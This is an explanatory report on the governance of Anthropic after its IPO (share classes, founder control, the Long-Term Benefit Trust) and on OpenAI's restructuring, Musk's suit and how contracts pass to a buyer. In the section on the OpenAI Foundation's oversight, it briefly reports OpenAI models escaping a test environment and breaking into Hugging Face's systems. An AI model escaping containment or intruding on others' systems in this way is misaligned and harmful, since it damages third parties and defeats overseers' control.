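Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, sets out five classes of common stock. The public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Claim on profits | Votes | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Public investors, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders |
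| N | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
| F | None | 50.1% of the general vote | A company owned by the seven co-founders |
| T | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| E | None | Certain limited matters only | Employees other than the co-founders |

The general vote covers most questions that shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

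Class N shares let Anthropic raise money from its largest partners without giving them a say. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus as cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reported.

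A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the stock market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, though they would still share the same 49.9 percent.

Partners have far more leverage through their contracts than through shares without votes. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. A supplier that wanted a use restriction removed could threaten to use these rights, though Zinner cautions that their existence is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The private sale reduced this leverage a little, because Google and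 AMD paid $12.5 billion in cash that Anthropic could otherwise have drawn only later and on conditions.

### How one share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes

Founders with ten votes per share lose their voting majority if they sell enough stock or the company issues enough to other people. The Class F share avoids both problems because its number of votes rises and falls with the total for all other shares.

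If all other shares have *V* general votes, the Class F share has *x* votes, where *x* / (*x* + *V*) = 0.501. Solving for *x* gives *V* × 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004 votes for every other vote. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares to pay for data centres, the Class F share has about 12.05 billion votes, and the founders' portion stays at 50.1 percent.

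The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which carry additional votes. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Under a ten-vote structure, donations on that scale could eventually lead them to lose control. At Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote.

This separates control from ownership even more than at Alphabet or Meta, so a founder would lose even less money if a restriction or a bad decision reduced profit.

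### When the founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Any four of them can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide equally over a merger. If Class A shareholders vote 70 percent in favour and 30 percent against, the Class F votes split the same way, and the merger gets 70 percent of the total. In effect, a deadlock among the founders leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders. Three founders who knew that most investors agreed with them could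 get their way by refusing to compromise with the other three.

The founders who remain in Founder LLC keep the full 50.1 percent until the Class F share lapses, which happens once there have been fewer than three of them for 90 days. If only three founders were left, two of them could outvote all other shareholders combined.

Once the share lapses, Class A holders will have the whole general vote but will not be able to replace the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the directors will then be split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares would have to win elections over several years to fill the three seats open to shareholders, and the trust would still choose the other four directors.

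### What the trust is and what it can do

Most trusts hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue trustees for neglecting their interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no such beneficiaries. Its aim matches Anthropic's purpose of benefiting humanity in the long term, but this gives the public no right to sue the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

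The trust has seats for five trustees, who fill the seats themselves by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has advised the government on national security.

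No outsider appoints or dismisses trustees, so investors cannot fill the trust with their own candidates. But before appointing anyone, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to oversee nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The committee cannot use the notice to veto an appointment, but management has a chance to object.

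The trust's main power comes from its single Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Zinner, one of those four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust might have only three directors in office, the same number that the general vote elects.

Something similar happened before the listing. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, but Jay Kreps, another trust-elected director, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found Kreps's seat still empty in early October, although the trustees had the power to fill it. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter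 at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, he could therefore have overruled all three trust-elected directors if the other two shareholder-elected directors supported him.

The prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company and choose its directors, but they cannot order staff to refuse a customer or rewrite a clause in the use policy.

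The charter as amended in September 2026 required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain acts, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene, or replace those directors. Changing the use policy is a different kind of act from these examples, and Anthropic has rewritten the policy many times as routine business.

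### How the 2026 design differs from the 2023 one

Anthropic's 2023 *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a trust of five financially disinterested members whose power over the board would grow until they could choose a majority of its directors. Investors and other shareholders would elect the rest. The company called the design an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

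By the time of the listing, the trust had reached its intended majority of four board seats out of seven. Its members still choose their successors and still have no financial stake. The larger change was to another board seat. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind sold to venture investors, elected one director separately. That seat is now filled by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

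Existing shareholders had to approve the founders' special shares, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking them to do so. The shareholders gave up most of their influence over a company that they expected to become much more valuable.

The trust is therefore safer from investors than it was in 2023, but the founders now hold a permanent majority of shareholder votes. The trustees were originally meant to balance a broad group of financial investors, but now they balance the seven founders, who mostly share the trustees' stated aims and who chose the original trustees.

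### Who can overrule the trust

Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. By default, then, the trust must consent before anyone can take away its power to elect directors. Only an express exception in the charter or the trust agreement could remove the need for that consent.

Anthropic's earlier documents contained exceptions of this kind. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines a charter that allowed the trust's shares to be changed in two ways. The first required separate approvals from several groups of shareholders, including 50 percent of the earliest preferred stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 85 percent of all general votes, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting stock. Holders of slightly more than 15 percent of those votes could have blocked the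 second route, but the first might still have been open.

The September 2026 charter was stricter, allowing Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. According to loops, any remaining way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the trust in its choice of directors.

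Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Reports on the Class E shares are consistent with this. Popular AI describes the shares as voting on "specified protections", and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to use them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

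On this reading, 50.1 percent of the general vote is not enough to override the trustees, so the employees are the trust's main protection against the founders. How much protection they offer depends on what share of them must approve an override. A popular chief executive might win the vote in a week if half were enough, but if it took 85 percent, a determined minority who had joined Anthropic for its safety work could stop the override.

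Employees are not fully independent either. Management hires, promotes and dismisses them, and those who own Anthropic stock gain when its price rises. When OpenAI's board, which was responsible for the company's mission, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, staff revolted in his support, and he returned four days later. Anthropic's employees might similarly support Amodei in a dispute with the trust. But they might side with the trust if the founders wanted to drop a restriction that many employees had joined the company to defend.

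The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends or passes to another holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. The legal duty to balance interests would therefore remain, but the people chosen to take it seriously would no longer be in place.

### Changing the charter's purpose

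Changing the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter would ordinarily require the board's approval and a majority of the outstanding votes. The Class F share supplies that majority by itself, even if every Class A holder votes against the change. The trust-elected directors can withhold the board's approval as long as all four are in office and vote together.

Under a higher threshold, the founders would again need votes from ordinary shareholders. If the charter required two thirds of the general vote, they would need another 16.6 percentage points from the 49.9 held by Class A, or about a third of the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would supply some of these. If Class E's protections cover the purpose, the founders would also need a majority of the employees' votes, or whatever larger share the charter sets.

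A dissatisfied board might not need to amend anything, because the current purpose is broad enough to allow almost any lawful product. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly described the filing as giving the company "wiggle room".

### Repealing the ban on autonomous weapons

If the Department of War renewed its demand in 2027 and Anthropic's management decided to permit fully autonomous weapons, no class of shareholders would get a vote, because the restriction is in the use policy and in contracts. Staff could post a new policy that took effect 30 days later.

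The board could block the change, but if the three directors elected by the general vote supported management, all four trust-elected directors would have to oppose it. If one defected, the opponents would have only three of the seven votes. The trustees could replace the defector, but they would have to find out about the plan, agree among themselves and appoint someone willing to overrule the company's founders. By then, the company might already have signed the contract.

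Pressure from ordinary investors would be much less effective. Even if every public shareholder wanted the defence revenue, they could not elect one director while the founders were united, so they could not vote to install a chief executive who would accept the contract. They could sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

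The trust could also bring about a repeal. If the trustees came to believe that democratic governments needed such weapons, they could choose four directors who agreed and would dismiss a chief executive who refused. The structure lets the trustees choose who makes the decision, but it doesn't settle what the decision will be, because neither the trust's purpose nor the company's mentions weapons.

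### Dropping benefit status

An ordinary public benefit corporation can lose its status after an investor buys most of the votes and replaces the board. An investor could not do this at Anthropic today, because even buying every Class A share would bring only 49.9 percent of the general vote, too little to pass an amendment or elect a director against the founders' wishes. The purchase would not affect the trust's four seats.

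The founders can block the change by refusing to vote the Class F share for it, and the trust-elected directors can block it by refusing to propose it. If both agree to it, no investor can stop them unless the charter sets a threshold above a simple majority. Employees might have a veto if their Class E votes cover the company's legal form.

Two events would weaken this protection. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, so investors would decide whether the amendment passed. If the Class F share lapsed, investors would have the whole general vote permanently. In either case, only the four directors the trust elects could still refuse the amendment.

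### Accepting a takeover

A merger normally needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the outstanding votes, so a buyer would have to persuade both the trust's directors and the founders. A buyer could not bypass them by buying shares directly from investors, because although Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, the number of Class F votes would rise to match.

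Unlike the trustees, who would gain nothing, the founders would have a personal reason to accept a high offer. At 30 percent above the listing price of $83, a buyer would pay $107.90 a share, and a founder with 240 million shares would gain almost $6 billion. If that founder gave away 80 percent as pledged, about $1.2 billion of the gain would remain. That is a lot of money, though it may matter less to someone who is already a billionaire.

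The trustees could also replace directors before the board voted, if they learned of the offer in time. The September charter required notice of a transfer of most of the company's shares, the kind of warning they would need.

But the trust might not survive a merger that its own directors approved. A merger can cancel the target's shares and replace its charter, and Delaware's separate class vote generally applies to charter amendments rather than mergers, unless the charter extends it. Without such a provision, the Class T share's protection would depend on its own terms or on the votes of the four directors the trustees had chosen. A buyer who wanted to remove the trust would therefore have reason to structure the deal as a merger.

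### Whether the trust is too weak

Critics doubted the trust long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, that Anthropic had not published the details, and that there was no public proof the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The listing addresses part of this criticism, because public shareholders cannot now control the board or pass a resolution against the founders, and the prospectus discloses much more of the structure.

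The debate now centres on the founders rather than the shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view. They have long experience of global health, economic policy, national security and physics, but none built a career in technical AI safety research. They could recognise an irresponsible chief executive, but might have trouble judging whether a particular model was reliable enough for a particular weapon.

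Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". This applies to the use policy because a trustee who objects to a new permission has to act through directors, who have to act through executives, who already know more about the customer and the model than the trustees or directors do. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, compared Anthropic's position with OpenAI's in 2023, when directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive and most of them soon lost their own seats. Investors cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees, but staff could threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI.

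Defenders of the trust can reply that a body may have considerable power even if others can overrule it. Congress can override a US president's veto, but the necessary votes are hard to assemble, and this changes what Congress attempts. The trust likewise makes founders negotiate with directors they did not choose. An override at a listed company would also be public, alerting customers, staff and the press to a dispute that a private company could have hidden.

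Some scholars see the possibility of an override as an advantage. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, compared Anthropic with OpenAI before either had listed. Both companies gave control to a body responsible for the mission. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, the paper argued that Anthropic had the better model because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. This would let investors act if a body with no financial stake pursued its own idea of the mission in ways that greatly harmed everyone else.

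That argument is weaker after the listing. If the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, outside investors have lost the power that made the design attractive to Fried and Reiter. This helps preserve Anthropic's weapons ban as long as the founders support it, because the investors most likely to want the revenue can no longer remove trustees who might defend the ban. If the founders change their minds, the ban will depend on four directors and on how Anthropic's employees vote.

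## OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's controlling body is a charity supervised by two state attorneys general, so OpenAI could not remove it without their agreement. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, may be able to overrule its trust with the employees' support and without any public official's agreement. In October 2025, the attorneys general allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, on conditions that protect its mission and safety decisions but do not mention its use policy.

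### Why a charity's purpose is harder to change

The shareholders of an ordinary company can vote to change its purpose and still own everything the company has. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors hold its money and property for the purpose stated in its charter. If they sell an asset, they must get fair value and spend the proceeds on that purpose. They can amend the charter, but the assets the charity already holds must generally still be used for the original purpose.

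The people a charity exists to help usually cannot sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the state attorney general acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries Delaware's attorney general represents in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The beneficiaries of an ordinary public benefit corporation have no such representative. California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, because California law covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there.

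How much this protection covers depends on how specific the nonprofit's purpose is. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. An attorney general could object if the directors gave away the charity's assets, but would find it much harder to show that a particular military contract conflicted with such a broad purpose.

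### From donations to capped profits

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that it would seek to release its technology openly and would not exist for anyone's private gain, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Musk's suit against the company. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020.

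By 2017 the founders doubted they could raise enough money from donations to build AGI. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped returns for investors and employees. They could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of what remained. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The nonprofit still controlled the business but no longer ran it directly.

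In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for up to $20 billion in profit, and in 2021 it invested $2 billion in return for up to $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with its return capped at $60 billion. The cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, so it would have passed $120 billion in 2028.

The nonprofit's board kept legal control throughout this period, but OpenAI still deleted its ban on military use in January 2024.

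### The abandoned plan and the recapitalisation

Altman told Microsoft in February 2022 that he wanted to restructure OpenAI, and one stated aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. When OpenAI's plan to do so became public in 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

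After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control and the business beneath it would become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI completed this recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership interests for new shares, on 28 October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent (University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). By late 2026 the foundation's stake had fallen to 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to 23.3 percent.

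The charity gave up the profit cap in return for ordinary shares. Suppose the old structure would have given investors the first $250 billion of profit and the charity everything above that. Out of $1 trillion in total profit, the charity would have received $750 billion, compared with $260 billion from a 26 percent stake. The new structure is better for the charity only if total profit stays below about $338 billion. This comparison ignores later dilution and the annual rise in Microsoft's limit, but it shows that the charity loses the most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable.

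The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors regardless of the size of its stake. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, elects four of seven directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but the conditions use the word "sole" only for appointments, so other shareholders might be able to dismiss a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

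### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI and California agreed on conditions for the restructuring in the state attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general set out largely the same conditions in a Statement of No Objection.

The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". Directors of a public benefit corporation may normally trade some of its public benefit for profit. The condition is in the company's charter as well as the memorandum.

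The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer.

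The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell control or material assets, or weaken the rights of Class N shares. The Class N requirement expressly covers changes made through a merger. Anthropic's trust may lack that protection.

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so to stop a change the foundation supported, he would have to persuade a court that it violated charity law or the agreement.

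The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. But some conditions last only as long as the foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and require notice. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

| Commitment | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors | The foundation's consent, after 21 days' notice to California |
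| The company's mission | The foundation's consent, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | An amendment to the company's charter, and California's agreement to release OpenAI from the condition |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Advance notice to California of any material change; abolishing the power would breach the memorandum |
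| The use policy | A decision by the company |

### Whether the conditions reach use restrictions

The memorandum does not list forbidden uses or require OpenAI to keep its use policy, enforce it, or give notice of changes to it. The closest provision is OpenAI's promise to keep reducing risks to "teens and others" from the development and deployment of AI, which OpenAI could satisfy in many ways.

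The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which is a 2018 statement of principles and not a certificate of incorporation. Delaware's conditions require the company to use those principles to carry out its mission. The Charter includes a commitment to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A ban on mass surveillance would fit that commitment well, but OpenAI could drop the ban and argue that the newly permitted use caused no such harm.

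The rule on safety and security could indirectly protect some restrictions, but the Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers. The campaign includes lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit credited with finding xAI's filings.

A ban on helping users make biological weapons almost certainly concerns safety, because OpenAI already tests models for that ability before releasing them, but limits on lawful political campaigning probably do not. Restrictions on autonomous weapons are harder to classify. An unreliable model that selects the wrong target is dangerous, but OpenAI might treat a weapons contract as a commercial sale of a model the committee had already approved.

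If the Department of War offered OpenAI $1 billion a year to drop its ban on directing autonomous weapons, what the directors could consider would depend on whether this is a safety question. If it is, they would have to ignore the money, but they could still accept if they believed that arming a democracy would benefit humanity. If it is not, they could also weigh the $1 billion, and a court would accept almost any reasonable balance.

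The committee could protect a restriction more directly by refusing to approve a model unless the company banned a particular use, as one of the measures required to reduce risk. The company could not then lift the ban without defying the committee. But the committee does not have to do this, and outsiders might not know if it did. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

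### Musk's attempt to enforce the original purpose

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and Microsoft was also a defendant. He argued that his donations, made on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and release its technology openly, had created a charitable trust. A charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create one, property and a charitable purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one.

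Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three of Musk's original 26 claims, which sought to recover money for the OpenAI nonprofit, because he had no standing to sue on its behalf, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because it was uncertain whether a trust existed. If one did, she wrote, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

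OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, made a similar point, telling Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company.

In January 2026 the judge ruled that Musk could sue over his own gifts. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed suits by people with a special interest in a trust, and in 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation for failing to fill a medical professorship on the terms of the gift. The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost his rights by donating through intermediaries, and left a jury to decide whether he had attached the two conditions to his gifts.

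The ruling suggests how a donor might protect a use restriction. If Musk had given his $38 million on the written condition that OpenAI never supply weapons, he could have asked a court to enforce it. A donor who merely approved of OpenAI's mission would have a much weaker case. Developers that raise their money from investors will have few donors who can set such conditions.

The evidence included private notes in which Brockman discussed leaving the nonprofit structure. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the organisation without Musk. OpenAI's witnesses said that Musk had demanded control, tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

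The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They considered claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so Musk could not rely on a breach that he knew or should have known about before August 2021. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019.

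The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive and accused Musk of holding back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk called the result a question of timing and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

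Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in July, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, that the judge had since issued an order that might allow Musk's separate antitrust claims to proceed. Those claims concern competition between AI companies and would not enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.

The time limit makes it very hard to protect a purpose that a company abandons gradually. An early change may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the full effect is clear, the deadline may have passed. The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's case, and California's memorandum expressly preserves their rights in other disputes.

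### Whether the foundation uses its power

Critics of the restructuring doubt that the foundation will stand up to the company. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

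A group of former employees also opposed the change and asked to submit a brief in Musk's case arguing that OpenAI should keep its nonprofit structure. The judge refused because the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organise the Not For Private Gain letters, welcomed two of the final conditions: the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

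In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. After the January 2026 ruling, OpenAI said it was focused on strengthening the foundation, which it called "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

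OpenAI had a better answer to Weissman after Kolter testified in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. His account is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever the company proposes, although it does not establish how long the delays lasted or whether they cost much money.

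The foundation's independence is less convincing. In September 2026, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The conditions required a second foundation-only director by late October, but OpenAI had not yet named one. It had instead added to both boards David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. If directors on both boards wanted the company to drop a use restriction, they would be unlikely to block the change from the foundation's board.

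The committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee cannot intervene until someone tells it about a problem, and most of the people who could tell it work for the company.

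A security failure in 2026 raised the same concern. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that these decisions call into question whether the company follows the mission-only rule. The decisions may equally have been mistakes by staff who never thought about profit. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee in time.

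### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. In May, commentators at the University of Western Australia expected a listing at the end of the year, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. By September, Not For Private Gain was citing reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner.

The attorneys general's conditions would survive an ordinary stock market listing, because the foundation and the company would still exist and selling shares does not end the memorandum. New investors would dilute the foundation's stake without gaining the power to appoint directors. OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to create most new kinds of shares with votes on directors, and would have to give California 21 days' notice before reducing the foundation's Class N rights.

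The safety committee's right of approval is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract that contains it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the foundation's control over the board would continue after a stock market listing.

As at Anthropic, a stock market listing would also let investors with only $2 million of shares sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. Those investors might just as easily want OpenAI to accept more military work as to refuse it.

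The foundation has a financial interest in that choice, unlike Anthropic's trustees. Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion in September. If dropping a restriction raised OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the foundation would gain almost $10 billion, which it could spend on curing diseases or its other causes. Its directors could sincerely conclude that the grants would do more good than the restriction, and a stock market listing would let them see every day how much keeping the restriction cost.

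## How contracts and policies pass to a buyer

OpenAI's agreement with California would survive a stock-market listing, but a buyer may be able to acquire a developer's business without taking on all of its promises. How much the buyer can avoid depends on whether it buys the company's shares, merges with it, buys its assets, or buys them out of bankruptcy.

Suppose a developer's use policy forbids weapons work. The developer has also promised a hospital group, in a negotiated contract, not to supply its models to any military. It trains the models with a method that a university patented and licensed to it for civilian use only.

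### Share purchases and mergers

In a share purchase, the developer gets new shareholders but remains a party to all its contracts. The hospital group can still enforce the developer's promise, and the university can still sue over military use. The buyer has made no such promise, so if it already has models of its own, it can sell those to the military unless the hospital group's contract also covers the developer's affiliates.

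In a merger, at least one company ceases to exist. Delaware Code's *§ 259. Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025) gives the surviving company all the merging companies' property and rights, and makes it "subject to all the restrictions, disabilities and duties of each". Other parties can enforce those duties as if the survivor had taken them on itself. If the developer merged into a defence manufacturer, the hospital group could argue that the manufacturer had now promised to keep its models away from the military.

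A buyer can avoid that risk with a reverse triangular merger, one of the most common ways to buy a US company, according to an explainer on JD Supra. The buyer forms an empty company and merges it into the developer. The empty company disappears, and the developer survives as the buyer's subsidiary, with its contracts still in its own name.

### When a merger counts as an assignment

Many contracts forbid either party to assign (transfer) them to someone else without the other's consent. Whether such a clause gives the hospital group or the university a say in a merger depends mainly on which company survives.

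In *PPG v. Guardian* (1979), a federal appeals court considered patent licences that Permaglass, a glass manufacturer, held but had no right to transfer. Permaglass merged into Guardian and ceased to exist. Guardian argued that the licences had passed to it automatically under state merger law. The court held that the merger was a transfer made without the consent of PPG, the patent owner, so Guardian could not use the patents.

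The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a different result in *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), where the company that held the rights survived the merger. As Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* recounts, Roche had obtained an exclusive but narrow licence to a diagnostic technology in 1992. In 2007 it bought BioVeris, which by then owned the technology, through a reverse triangular merger. Meso Scale, which also had rights in the technology, said the deal breached a clause against assignment "by operation of law or otherwise". Vice Chancellor Donald Parsons disagreed, because BioVeris held its rights both before and after the merger. The law firm BakerHostetler wrote that the ruling confirmed deal lawyers' long-held assumption that a reverse triangular merger works like a share purchase.

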